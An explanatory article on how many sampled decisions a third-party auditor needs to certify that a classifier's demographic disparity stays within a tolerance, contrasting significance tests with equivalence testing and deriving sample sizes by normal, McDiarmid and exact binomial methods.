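# How many samples it takes to certify a limit on demographic disparity, and what this means for third-party audits

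## What does it mean to certify a limit on demographic disparity?

A classifier is a computer program that takes in facts about a person and returns one of two decisions, such as accept or reject. Lenders use classifiers to grant or refuse loans, and employers use them to screen job applications. A classifier's demographic disparity is the difference between the rates at which it accepts members of two groups, defined by race or sex, for instance. A law or contract may limit this disparity, and someone then has to check that the classifier stays within the limit. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) observes that regulators, developers and the people affected increasingly want an independent third party to do the checking.

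Suppose a lender uses a classifier to decide on applications for small loans. Across the whole population the lender serves, the classifier accepts 35 percent of group 1 and 30 percent of group 0. An investor buys the loans under a contract that allows the two rates to differ by at most ten percentage points, and hires an auditor. None of the three parties knows the population rates, so the auditor has to work from a sample of decisions.

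### The gap and the ratio

Write p₁ and p₀ for the acceptance rates of the two groups. The demographic disparity, or gap for short, is

D = p₁ − p₀ = 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05.

Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) use this definition in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*. Demographic parity is the condition D = 0. They note that exact parity may be too strict in some cases, and work with the looser condition |D| ≤ δ. The tolerance, δ, is the largest absolute gap that the rule or contract allows, which is 0.10 for the lender. The margin, m = δ − |D|, is the distance from the true absolute gap to the tolerance, which is 0.05 for the lender.

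American employment practice has mostly worked with a different number. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the highest group, and the four-fifths rule compares it with 0.8. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) is an early restatement of the rule in the language of classifiers. The gap and the ratio can part company badly:

| Acceptance rates | Gap | Impact ratio | Within a tolerance of 0.10? | At least 0.8? |
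|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 and 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.86 | yes | yes |
| 0.06 and 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.17 | yes | no |
| 0.90 and 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.83 | no | yes |

The table follows from the fact that a ratio of at least 0.8 means a gap of at most one fifth of the higher rate. The four-fifths rule would therefore permit a gap of 0.07 for the lender, whose higher rate is 0.35, but only 0.012 if the higher rate were 0.06. A tolerance of 0.10 is more lenient than the four-fifths rule when the higher rate is below 0.50, where the two limits are equal. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024) uses ε for the permitted shortfall in both conditions, which is harmless as long as nobody applies a value of ε from one condition to the other.

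Neither the gap nor the ratio is the right measure in general. In the second row, a member of group 1 is six times as likely to get a loan as a member of group 0, which the gap does not show. The ratio does not show that in both of the first two rows, five more of every hundred members of group 0 would get a loan if their group had group 1's rate. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) requires an insurer to meet both a gap limit and a ratio limit to pass. A contract that sets only one limit should at least specify which measure it uses.

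The legal basis for such limits in the United States has changed considerably in 2026. The four-fifths rule comes from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies generally treat a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The fuller text, which *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) reproduces, also allows smaller differences to count when they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and allows evidence from a longer period when the numbers are too small to be reliable. The Justice Department concluded on June 9, 2026 that the Guidelines are unlawful, and the Office of Personnel Management then removed its references to them. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent its own proposed rescission to the White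 House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped liability for disparate impact (unequal results without proof of intent) from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* gives July 21, 2026 as the effective date. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that this liability remains under the Fair Housing Act for home lending and under some state laws. This is why the lender's limit here comes from a contract, though the statistics are the same whoever sets it.

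### What the audit record must contain

To measure the gap, an auditor needs to know the decision about each person and the person's group, but not whether the decision was correct, as Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) note in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*. Other fairness measures compare error rates, which do require knowing whether decisions were correct. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) presents one of these alongside the gap and the ratio: the equal opportunity difference, which is the difference between the groups' true positive rates. A group's true positive rate is the share of its members deserving a yes who got one. For a lender, the people deserving a yes are those who would repay. The lender finds out whether borrowers repay only after months or years, and it usually never finds out whether the people it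 refused would have repaid. Error-rate audits can also need more people. In an example with an income-prediction model, Singh and colleagues found that testing for a difference in true positive rates required a sample about 1.6 times as large as testing for demographic parity.

The drawback of this convenience is that certifying a limit on the gap does not establish how a lender chooses applicants within each group. A lender could accept the most creditworthy 35 percent of applicants in group 1 and a random 35 percent in group 0, and the gap would be exactly zero.

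The record needs at least two columns, and a usable one has more. Huang and Hooker have the auditor store the time and model version with every output, so that outputs from two classifiers are not mixed unnoticed, and fix the tolerance, test and sample design before looking at any data. Their record also includes each customer's legitimate risk factors, because they test whether prices differ between groups after allowing for risk. The plain gap does not allow for risk. The auditor must also know how people came to be in the file. Singh and colleagues suggest drawing at random within each group from the target population, which for a lender means the applicants in its area of operation. Where that is impossible, they say the conclusion covers only the population from which the sample came.

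### Three things an auditor might be asked to do

Suppose the auditor draws 200 decisions from each group and finds 72 acceptances in group 1 and 58 in group 0. The observed rates are 0.36 and 0.29, so the estimated gap is 0.07. The usual normal approximation gives a 90 percent confidence interval of about −0.01 to 0.15. Intervals computed this way contain the true gap in nine samples out of ten.

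If the investor wanted an estimate, the job is done: 0.07, give or take 0.08.

If the investor wanted proof of a violation, the auditor has none. To prove a violation, an auditor presumes that the gap is within the tolerance and looks for evidence strong enough to overturn that presumption. Tang and colleagues do this with a lower confidence bound on the gap, and declare a violation only when the bound is above the tolerance. A bound between zero and the tolerance means that there is a real gap but not enough evidence that it is too large. They separate these cases because a large enough sample will detect even a trivial gap. They call their procedure "violation certification", which is the opposite of the certificate needed here, one showing that the gap is within the tolerance.

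The auditor cannot issue the investor a certificate of compliance either. Such a certificate states that the absolute gap is at most δ, and it must come from a procedure with a known limit on how often it passes a violating classifier. Huang and Hooker start from the opposite hypothesis, that the absolute gap is at or beyond the tolerance, and pass a firm only if the whole interval lies between −δ and +δ. A firm fails if the whole interval lies outside that band. Any other result gets the verdict "Insufficient Information", which they explicitly say is not a pass. The lender gets this verdict because its interval reaches 0.15, even though its classifier's true gap is well within the tolerance.

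Choosing a presumption means choosing where the burden of proof lies. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes an "optimist", who presumes the model is fair until the data show otherwise, and a "pessimist", who presumes it is unfair. Researchers disagree about whether a false accusation or a false certificate is worse. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, consider a false certificate worse and guard against it more strictly. Tang and colleagues stress the harm a false accusation does to regulators and firms. Singh and colleagues recommend the optimist's test for external audits, because rejecting its presumption shows that the model is unfair, and suggest that internal auditors might reverse it. That advice suits an outsider trying to expose a reluctant firm, but not one whose client will rely on a certificate. Even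 so, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, issue a certificate whenever the data fail to rule out a gap of zero.

### False certification and power

Two probabilities describe how good a certifying procedure is. The false-certification rate, α, is the highest probability with which the audit passes a classifier whose gap exceeds the tolerance. Power is the probability that the audit passes a classifier that complies by a given margin. In symbols,

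α = the highest value of P(pass) over all p₁, p₀ with |p₁ − p₀| > δ,

power at margin m = P(pass) when |p₁ − p₀| = δ − m.

Power may depend on the acceptance rates themselves as well as on the margin, so an auditor who promises a certain power should state the rates or assume the worst case. Power also has a different meaning in certification than in ordinary significance testing. Singh and colleagues use it for the chance of catching an unfair model, whereas a certifier uses it, as Huang and Hooker do, for the chance that a fair model passes.

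The false-certification rate (α) and power mean little unless read together. An auditor who never passes a firm has a false-certification rate of zero, but also has zero power. An auditor who ignores the data and passes one firm in twenty at random has a respectable α of 0.05, but power of only 0.05, which is useless. An auditor needs sample data to get power above α.

However the audit is designed, the sample it needs depends on the margin between the classifier's true gap and the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.10 and α = 0.05, so the audit may pass a non-compliant classifier at most 5% of the time. A classifier with a gap of exactly 0.10 complies and one with a gap of 0.1001 does not, but they produce practically the same data, so the audit can pass the compliant one at most about 5% of the time too. A firm whose classifier is right at the limit should therefore expect to be refused certification,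 and a firm with a small margin needs a large sample to show that it complies.

α limits the chance that a classifier in violation is certified, not the chance that a certified classifier is in violation. Suppose 90 of every 100 classifiers submitted to the auditor barely violate the limit, α is 0.05, and power is 0.80. On average, 4.5 violators pass along with 8 of the 10 classifiers that comply, so more than a third of the certificates are false. If only 10 of the 100 were violators, fewer than one certificate in a hundred would be false. The auditor sets α but doesn't control the mix of firms that apply, so α alone doesn't determine the share of certificates that are false.

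### Decisions already made and decisions to come

Suppose now that the lender is small, receives 100 applications from each group in a year, and hands over the complete file. It accepted 35 people from group 1 and 30 from group 0. If the question is whether last year's decisions kept within the limit, there is nothing to infer. The gap in those decisions was 0.05, exactly, and provided the file is accurate no sampling error attaches to the answer. (If the lender hands over a random part of the file, sampling error returns, and shrinks to nothing as the part approaches the whole.)

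The investor who will buy next year's loans needs to know about future applicants, and for that even the complete file is only a sample. Last year's 200 applicants were some of the many people who might have applied, and next year others will. The randomness comes from who applies, because an ordinary classifier has none of its own. Huang and Hooker emphasise that a pricing algorithm usually returns the same price for the same profile every time.

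With so few applicants, the gap in a year's decisions can differ greatly from the gap in the true rates. Suppose the true rates are 0.35 and 0.30, and neither the classifier nor the kind of people who apply changes. In roughly one year out of five, the lender's decisions will still show an absolute gap of more than 0.10, just because of who happened to apply. If the true rates are instead 0.40 and 0.25, the true gap is well over the limit, but the decisions will show a gap of 0.10 or less in about one year out of four. A year within the limit therefore doesn't show that the classifier complies.

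So a contract should state whether the verdict is about past decisions or about the population the classifier serves. A claim for compensation over last year's loans depends on the decisions made that year. A certificate for a deployed classifier concerns D, the gap in the population it serves, so the auditor has to allow for sampling error even with a record of every past decision. The certificate also depends on the assumption that the classifier and the applicants stay as they were, which past decisions cannot establish.

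### The developer and the auditor

The developer and the auditor both work from limited data, but they face different problems. The developer has to choose the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes among those with |D| ≤ δ. In the setting of Zeng and colleagues, a credit lender's training data contain each person's features (such as education and income), group, and outcome (repayment or default). The best classifier within this limit accepts people whose probability of repayment is above a threshold, which may have to differ between groups to keep |D| within δ. The developer has to estimate both the probabilities and the thresholds.

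The auditor has no say in how the classifier is built and sees only some of its decisions. Cherian and Candès assume that the auditor has an "audit trail", a set of predictions on data that the developer held out from training, but cannot see inside the model. The data must be held out because a developer can tune a classifier until it looks compliant on the training data, even if it isn't compliant on new data. Singh and colleagues assume that the auditor can submit cases and see the classifier's answers, but that the developer may be unwilling to share data.

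The developer does, however, determine the margin, which the auditor depends on. Accuracy tends to improve as the permitted gap grows, so a developer who cares about accuracy has reason to let the gap approach the limit. When Zeng and colleagues trained their method on the "Adult" dataset, a standard collection of census records, with δ set to 0.10, the gap averaged 0.096 over 1,000 repetitions. A classifier with that gap complies, but its margin is 0.004, less than a tenth of the lender's.

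## Does finding no significant disparity certify compliance?

Finding no significant disparity does not certify compliance. It means only that the sample did not contain strong evidence of a gap. The gap may be small, or the sample may be too small to detect a larger one, and the auditor cannot tell which from the finding alone. Huang and Hooker write that significance testing "cannot provide positive evidence of fairness". Some recent methods still issue certificates on the basis of a non-significant result.

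### Three null hypotheses

In statistical terms, the auditor's presumption is the null hypothesis. Rejecting the null is evidence against it, but failing to reject it is not evidence for it. Fairness auditors use three different nulls:

- The gap is zero: D = 0.
- The gap is within the tolerance: |D| ≤ δ.
- The gap is at or beyond the tolerance: |D| ≥ δ.

Rejecting a zero gap shows that some gap exists, perhaps a trivial one. Rejecting a gap within the tolerance proves a violation. Only an auditor who rejects a gap at or beyond the tolerance has evidence of compliance. (A gap of exactly δ complies, but including that one point in the null makes no practical difference.)

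Suppose a classifier accepts 35 percent of group 1 and 20 percent of group 0, so its gap of 0.15 exceeds the tolerance of 0.10. The auditor has 50 decisions from each group and tests at the 5 percent level. The table compares this classifier's chance of passing with that of the lender's classifier, which complies because it accepts 35 percent and 30 percent.

| Null hypothesis | The classifier passes if the auditor | Chance of passing, gap 0.15 | Chance of passing, gap 0.05 |
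|---|---|---|---|
| The gap is zero | fails to reject it | 60% | 92% |
| The gap is at most 0.10 | fails to reject it | 86% | 99% |
| The gap is at least 0.10 | rejects it | almost 0% | almost 0% |

The 60 percent comes from the standard error, which measures how much the observed gap varies from sample to sample:

SE = √(0.35 × 0.65 / 50 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 50) ≈ 0.088.

A two-sided 5 percent test rejects a zero gap only when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, or about 0.17 here. The observed gap varies around its true value of 0.15 and is below 0.17 about 60 percent of the time.

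Testing against the tolerance instead of a zero gap makes it even easier for a noncompliant classifier to pass if the auditor still treats a failure to reject as a pass. The observed gap then has to exceed about 0.24 before the auditor finds against the classifier. With the last null, neither classifier passes. At these acceptance rates, even an observed gap of zero would have a 90 percent interval of about −0.15 to 0.15, which extends past the tolerance on both sides, so fifty decisions per group are too few to show compliance.

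The 5 percent level of the zero-gap test limits how often the auditor wrongly finds a gap where none exists, but not how often the auditor issues a false certificate. With 50 decisions per group and a tolerance of 0.10, the false-certification rate is about 83 percent when the gap is just over the tolerance and the acceptance rates are close to one half.

The test is also easier to pass with less data, whether or not the classifier complies. With 20 decisions per group instead of 50, the violating classifier passes the zero-gap test about 80 percent of the time, and with 200 it passes about 7 percent of the time. The complying classifier passes 92 percent of the time with 50 decisions per group, but only 8 percent of the time with 2,000, because the test reliably detects a gap of 0.05 in a sample that large. A firm facing this test therefore has an incentive to hand over as few records as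 it can.

### A certificate for not rejecting a zero gap

Tang and colleagues base their January 2026 certificate on the null hypothesis that all groups have zero disparity. For demographic parity, they measure a group's disparity as its acceptance rate minus the acceptance rate of the whole population.

Their test uses empirical likelihood, a method that does not assume the data follow any particular distribution. The auditor gives each of the n records a weight pᵢ, with the weights adding up to one. Without any hypothesis about the disparity, the product of the weights is largest when every record has the same weight, 1/n. The auditor then looks for the weights with the largest product among those that make the weighted disparity exactly zero. The test statistic measures how far these are from equal weights:

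ℓ = −2 × the sum of log(n pᵢ) over all records.

If the sample has no disparity, the weights stay equal and ℓ is zero. The more unequal the auditor has to make the weights to remove the disparity, the larger ℓ becomes. Tang and colleagues prove that when the true disparities are zero, ℓ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples. For a single gap, a 5 percent test rejects the hypothesis of zero disparity when ℓ is above 3.84. Below that value, their algorithm returns "Model fairness certified".

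Suppose the auditor finds 18 acceptances among 50 members of group 1 and 10 among 50 members of group 0. To remove the disparity, the auditor gives less weight to the accepted members of group 1 and more to those of group 0, until both weighted rates are 0.28. The statistic is about 3.2, so the auditor certifies the classifier. Yet the observed gap is 0.16, well over the tolerance, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.33.

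Tang and colleagues' statistical method is good. In 2,000 simulated audits with 2,000 records and two groups, its 95 percent confidence regions contained the true disparities 94.75 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the resampling method of Cherian and Candès. A faster variant took about two seconds on a task that took the resampling method 50 minutes. But Tang and colleagues draw the wrong conclusion from the confidence region. They check whether it contains zero, when certifying compliance requires that the whole region lie within the tolerance.

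Other auditing methods also focus on avoiding false accusations. *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) provides a confidence interval for the impact ratio to control the risk of wrongly detecting unfairness. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) describes a protocol in which the auditor simulates decisions in a "declared fair world" and checks whether the observed disparity would be surprising there. A disparity that passes this check could still be large. But the protocol requires the auditor to report the observed disparity and its uncertainty along with the verdict, so a reader can see when a reassuring result is based on little data.

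### Certifying a violation

Tang and colleagues moved from a zero gap to a tolerance in October 2026. They assume that the auditor has settled in advance which direction of disparity is harmful. In the notation used here, their hypotheses are

null: 0 ≤ D ≤ δ, alternative: D > δ.

The null hypothesis now covers a range of gaps, and the auditor wants to limit false accusations for all of them. It is enough to limit them at D = δ, which statisticians call the least favourable case, because false accusations are most likely there. If the tolerance is 0.10 and the auditor has 200 decisions per group, a classifier with a gap of 0.10 is wrongly flagged by a 5 percent test 5 percent of the time. The lender's classifier, which has a gap of 0.05, is flagged only about 0.3 percent of the time, because it takes a much unluckier sample to make it look like a violator.

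The test statistic compares the best empirical-likelihood fit within the tolerance with the best fit overall. If the observed gap is within the tolerance, the two fits are the same and the statistic is zero. When the true gap equals the tolerance, this happens in about half of all large samples. In the other half, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. To keep the overall error rate at 5 percent, the auditor therefore needs the critical value that this chi-squared distribution exceeds 10 percent of the time, which is 2.71 instead of 3.84. The square root of 2.71 is 1.645, the standard cutoff for a one-sided 5 percent test.

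This test certifies violations, so failing to flag a classifier does not certify that it complies. Tang and colleagues ran simulations that divided 1,000 records among 26 groups, about 38 each, and set the tolerance at 0.25 for an outcome with a standard deviation of 1. When every group was over the limit by 0.20, the test (with a correction for testing many groups) found only 12 percent of the violations, so an auditor who treated the other 88 percent as compliant would have been wrong about all of them.

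They offer a separate procedure, sensitivity screening, for early warnings, where a missed violation may be worse than a false alarm. The auditor splits a group's records into two halves and pairs each record in one half with a record in the other. One part of the statistic uses the differences within pairs. The other part uses the sums, and counts only when the sums suggest the gap is over the tolerance. In the same simulation, the more sensitive of their two screening methods found 46 percent of the violations. But when every group was exactly at the limit, it falsely flagged at least one group in 90 percent of simulated audits, compared with 5 percent for violation certification.

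Some of the screening method's alerts carry no information about disparity. The difference between two members of the same group averages zero whatever that group's disparity is, so the first part of the statistic triggers an alert by chance in about 5 percent of audits. Tang and colleagues say that an alert is not a formal finding of violation.

They also applied both procedures to COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Here the disparity is the difference between African-American and Caucasian defendants in the share of those labelled high-risk who reoffended, rather than a gap in acceptance rates. With 90 percent confidence, violation certification put the difference at 2.51 percentage points or more, higher than the 1.87 points that Cherian and Candès had certified. The two screening methods gave 2.09 and 2.35 points. The 2.51-point bound certifies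 a violation if the tolerance is one point. With a tolerance of three points, there is no violation finding or screening alert, but it remains quite possible that the true difference exceeds three points.

### Certifying compliance

Drug regulators faced the same problem decades ago. A manufacturer of a generic drug has to show that it acts like the original, and a trial that detects no difference may have been too small to detect one. Huang and Hooker trace the regulators' solution, equivalence testing, to Schuirmann, who introduced it to pharmaceutical regulation in 1987. It requires the manufacturer to reject the hypothesis that the two drugs differ by more than a stated amount. A non-inferiority trial is the one-sided version, which shows only that a new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than the stated amount.

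A limit on the absolute gap has two sides, since the classifier may favour either group. The auditor therefore runs two one-sided tests, one of D ≥ δ and the other of D ≤ −δ, and issues a certificate only after rejecting both. Writing D̂ for the observed gap, the conditions at the 5 percent level are

D̂ + 1.645 × SE < δ and D̂ − 1.645 × SE > −δ.

This is the same as requiring the whole 90 percent confidence interval to lie between −δ and δ.

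The auditor can run each of the two tests at 5 percent and still keep the false-certification rate to at most 5 percent, because a classifier can break the limit in only one direction at a time. Suppose its true gap is δ or more. A false certificate then requires the auditor to reject D ≥ δ, which is true, and this happens at most 5 percent of the time. Having to reject D ≤ −δ as well can only make a false certificate rarer. The same reasoning applies if the true gap is −δ or less. If the limit protects only one of the groups, a single test is enough.

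Equivalence testing also reverses the effect of sample size. More data narrow the interval, which makes a compliant firm more likely to pass and a noncompliant one less likely. With 2,000 decisions per group, the lender's classifier would pass about 96 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent under the zero-gap test.

Huang and Hooker tried equivalence testing on car insurance quotes from 34 companies in Illinois, comparing mostly minority zip codes with white zip codes of similar risk. USAA Casualty's premiums were about 9.5 percent higher in the minority zip codes, with a 90 percent interval of about 8 to 11 percent, well within the 25 percent limit on the ratio. But the gap also had to stay within $18.51 a year, and its interval in dollars ran from about $30 to $40, so the company failed, as did the other 33. A conventional test for a zero gap would also have flagged all 34, so this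 dataset does not show that equivalence testing changes verdicts. The quotes were also for a single driver profile, and Huang and Hooker present them as an illustration, not a definitive audit of any company.

The COMPAS data show the difference between the designs better. In January, Tang and colleagues gave a 90 percent interval of 2.2 to 5.5 percentage points for the same difference between African-American and Caucasian defendants. The interval excludes zero, so COMPAS failed their zero-gap test, regardless of how large a gap an auditor would tolerate. If we take the interval at face value, an auditor with a tolerance of one point would find a violation, one with a tolerance of six points would certify compliance, and one with a tolerance of three points could not conclude either.

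The interval is probably too narrow, though, because Tang and colleagues treat the Caucasian rate as known when they estimated it from the same data. Their October paper requires the error in this reference rate to be negligible, which is not plausible for 2,174 people divided between two groups. Allowing for error in both rates would roughly double the width, giving an interval of about 0.6 to 7 points. The auditor could then prove neither violation nor compliance at any of the three tolerances. A 95 percent interval would reach roughly to zero, so an auditor using the January rule might have certified COMPAS as fair just because the estimate was more uncertain.

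### Who should bear the uncertainty?

Developers have good reason to worry about equivalence testing. A small lender with a perfectly fair classifier and 50 decisions per group has practically no chance of getting a certificate at ordinary acceptance rates. If its customers or regulators treat the missing certificate as a sign of guilt, the lender suffers for being small. A false accusation, the harm Tang and colleagues stress, would also hurt it.

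People subject to the classifier have the opposite worry. If a failure to find a violation counts as compliance, a firm can earn a certificate with a small sample, and the people it wrongly rejects then have to argue against that certificate. Cherian and Candès want all of their bounds to hold at once with 95 percent probability when they certify groups, but they allow up to one flag in ten to be false on average when they flag groups. Huang and Hooker argue that the firm should bear the burden because it controls the system under test.

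The firm controls the records, which is another reason to put the burden of proof on it, at least for certificates. Having to prove compliance gives the firm a reason to supply more data, whereas it would gain by supplying less if it passed by default. This argument doesn't justify punishing a firm that fails to prove compliance. An auditor can require equally strong evidence for a certificate and an accusation, and give no verdict when the evidence is too weak for either.

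In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) also allow for an inconclusive result. As decisions come in, they compare how well the best compliant and best violating explanations fit the data. They accept the classifier when the compliant explanation makes the data about 4.8 times as likely as the violating one does, but reject it only when the violating explanation makes the data 16 times as likely as the compliant one does. These thresholds correspond to nominal error rates of 20 percent for false acceptance and 5 percent for false rejection, so they favour the developer. Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not claim to guarantee either rate, so an acceptance is not a certificate in the sense used here.

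In one of Huang and Hooker's experiments, two models had true-positive-rate gaps of 0.075 and 0.082, both above the tolerance of 0.05. In 20 runs on each model, the auditor never accepted either one, but it reached no conclusion in 80 percent of runs for the first and 70 percent for the second. When an audit is inconclusive, Huang and Hooker recommend collecting more data or following an escalation procedure set in advance. The lender and the investor could agree, for example, that after an inconclusive audit the investor buys fewer loans until the lender has made enough decisions for another audit.

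## How many decisions does a random-sample audit need?

An auditor needs about 1,082 decisions from each group to certify the lender's classifier. This figure is based on a true gap of 0.05, a tolerance of 0.10, a false-certification rate of 5 percent and an 80 percent chance of passing. An auditor who wants a guarantee that does not depend on approximation may need as many as 3,599. The lender receives 100 applications from each group in a year, so supplying even the smaller number would take almost eleven years.

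Goyal, Cen and Ho found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that access to a classifier's inner layers is a poor substitute for seeing more of its decisions. They trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps, then trained neural networks to estimate each gap using 4 to 100 queries. More queries and larger networks improved the estimates more than access to the inner layers did. However, they measured the average error of the estimates and not the chance that an audit would pass a classifier whose gap exceeds the limit.

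### The normal approximation

Suppose the auditor draws n decisions at random from each group. The standard error of the observed gap is

SE = √(V / n), where V = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀).

For the lender, V = 0.2275 + 0.21 = 0.4375. The equivalence test passes a classifier only if the observed gap is at least 1.645 standard errors below the tolerance. The observed gap varies around its true value, δ − m, and in 80 percent of samples it is less than 0.842 standard errors above that value. The classifier therefore passes 80 percent of the time if the cutoff is exactly that far above the true gap:

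δ − 1.645 SE = (δ − m) + 0.842 SE.

The tolerance cancels, which leaves m = (1.645 + 0.842) SE. Substituting for SE and solving for n gives

n = (z for 1 − α + z for power)² × V / m².

Here "z for 1 − α" is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability 1 − α, which is 1.645 when α is 0.05. For the lender,

n = 6.18 × 0.4375 / 0.05² ≈ 1,082.

With that many decisions per group the standard error is 0.020, and the lender passes if its observed gap is below about 0.067.

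Stricter requirements add fewer decisions than one might expect. Raising the power to 90 percent takes 1,499 decisions per group, and lowering the false-certification rate to 1 percent instead takes 1,757. An auditor who has no estimate of the acceptance rates can use the largest possible V, which is 0.5, and collect 1,237 decisions per group.

Singh and colleagues use a more cautious version of the formula, with 1.96 in place of 1.645. Because their test is one-sided, that cutoff produces a false finding 2.5 percent of the time, half the rate they specify. The lender would need 1,374 decisions per group under their version, about a quarter more.

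The formula accounts for only one of the two one-sided tests in an equivalence test. That is enough for the lender, whose gap is 0.05 from the upper limit and 0.15 from the lower one, but not for a classifier with a gap near zero. If both groups had an acceptance rate of 0.35, the formula would give 282 decisions per group. Each test would then succeed 80 percent of the time, but both would succeed only about 60 percent of the time. An 80 percent chance of passing both requires 390 decisions per group. Huang and Hooker's planning formula has the same form and the same problem, so an auditor who uses it for a firm with no gap will get less power than planned.

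### A guarantee without the approximation

The normal approximation can fail badly in small samples. Suppose a classifier accepts 10.1 percent of group 1 and nobody in group 0, which violates a tolerance of 0.10. If an auditor draws 20 decisions from each group, 12 percent of such samples will contain no acceptances. The observed gap and its estimated standard error are then both zero, so the auditor certifies the classifier. The false-certification rate is therefore 12 percent instead of the intended 5 percent.

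This is an extreme case of a general problem with the usual interval, called the Wald interval, which replaces the unknown rates in V with the observed ones. *The Elliptically Optimal Confidence Interval* (2026) shows that this substitution makes the interval too short on average, so it contains the true difference less often than it should. The error is negligible with a thousand decisions per group and acceptance rates around one third, but not with few decisions or rates near zero.

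McDiarmid's inequality gives the auditor a cutoff that works for every sample size and every pair of acceptance rates. It applies to any quantity calculated from independent observations, provided that changing one observation can move the result only so far. If changing observation i moves the result by at most cᵢ, then the probability that the result falls short of its expected value by t or more is at most

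exp(−2t² / Σcᵢ²).

In the audit there are 2n decisions, and reversing any one of them moves the observed gap by 1/n. The sum of the squares is therefore 2n × 1/n² = 2/n, and the probability is at most exp(−nt²). Setting this equal to α gives t = √(ln(1/α) / n). The auditor certifies the classifier if

|D̂| + √(ln(1/α) / n) ≤ δ.

*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) states the same bound for groups of different sizes n₁ and n₀, where the probability is at most exp(−2n₁n₀t² / (n₁ + n₀)). The bound covers errors in one direction, which is all that a certificate needs. (For errors in either direction the bound doubles, a factor that one of the paper's proofs omits.)

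To find the sample size, the auditor applies the inequality a second time, now to the chance that a compliant classifier looks worse than it is. The margin has to cover both allowances:

n = (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/(1 − power)))² / m² = (1.731 + 1.269)² / 0.05² ≈ 3,599.

The extra 2,517 decisions per group have three benefits. The false-certification rate is at most 5 percent whatever the acceptance rates are, instead of roughly 5 percent when the approximation is good. The auditor does not have to estimate V in advance. The audit is also more accurate than the lender asked for. With 3,599 decisions per group, the lender's true chance of passing is about 97 percent, and a classifier just over the limit would pass less than 1 percent of the time. The inequality has to hold for the worst possible data, so it overstates the chance of error on the data an auditor is likely to see.

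To reduce the number of decisions needed, the auditor can use the distribution-free cutoff for the verdict, where a guarantee matters most, and the normal approximation only to predict the power. The lender then needs about 2,094 decisions per group. If the prediction is slightly off, a compliant lender's chance of passing differs slightly from 80 percent, but the limit on false certificates still holds.

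A distribution-free method still relies on assumptions. McDiarmid's inequality requires independent decisions, and the auditor must draw them at random from the right population. If the lender chooses which records to hand over, no cutoff can make the audit valid.

When decisions are easy to generate, an auditor can make false certificates extremely rare. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019) describes Verifair, a tool that queries a classifier with simulated applicants until it has enough answers for a verdict. With a one-in-ten-billion allowed chance of error, it finished in 697 seconds on a neural network with about 16 million parameters. Such a small error rate is feasible because n in the fixed-sample formula grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. At that false-certification rate, the lender would need 14,725 decisions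 per group, about four times as many as at 5 percent. Few lenders have that many real applicants, however, and the reliability of a verdict from simulated ones depends on how accurate the population model that generated them is.

### Exact binomial intervals

Methods that use the exact binomial distribution of the number of acceptances fall between the normal approximation and McDiarmid's inequality. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) explains that an "exact" interval has at least its stated coverage at every sample size, not just in the limit of large samples.

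The standard exact interval for a single rate is the Clopper–Pearson interval. It runs from the lowest to the highest acceptance rate at which the observed number of acceptances would still be plausible. Both ends are quantiles of a beta distribution, which any statistics package can calculate. With no acceptances among 20 people, the 97.5 percent upper bound is 17 percent. An auditor who used this bound would not have certified the classifier that the normal approximation wrongly certified.

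To certify a gap this way, the auditor can take a 97.5 percent upper bound on group 1's rate and a 97.5 percent lower bound on group 0's rate, and check that they differ by no more than the tolerance. Both bounds hold in at least 95 percent of samples, so the chance of a false certificate is at most 5 percent. The lender would need about 2,300 decisions per group. Most of the increase over 1,082 comes from treating the groups separately, which allows for unrepresentative samples in both groups at once. *Optimal confidence interval for the difference of proportions* (2023) also describes Clopper–Pearson intervals as generally too wide, even for one group.

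Working with the difference directly is more efficient. Zielinski (2019), in *A New Exact Confidence Interval for the Difference of Two Binomial Proportions*, constructs an interval using only the sample sizes and the observed difference, with coverage at least as high as stated. An auditor can also use the observed difference alone and set the cutoff for whichever pair of acceptance rates makes a false certificate most likely. An audit of the lender then needs about 1,200 decisions per group, so exactness by itself adds only about a tenth to the sample in this case.

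*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that shorter exact intervals seem to lose some natural property of intervals, such as nestedness, which means that the 95 percent interval lies inside the 99 percent one. Without nestedness, a classifier could pass an audit at the 99 percent level and fail it at the 95 percent level, a result that an auditor would struggle to explain to a client.

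Exact methods are most useful when acceptance rates are low, because they remain valid with few acceptances and account for how little rates near zero vary. For a classifier that accepts 6 percent of group 1 and 1 percent of group 0, the normal approximation gives 164 decisions per group at a margin of 0.05. Group 0 would then have only one or two acceptances, far too few for the approximation to be trustworthy. McDiarmid's inequality still gives 3,599 because it doesn't account for the lower variation.

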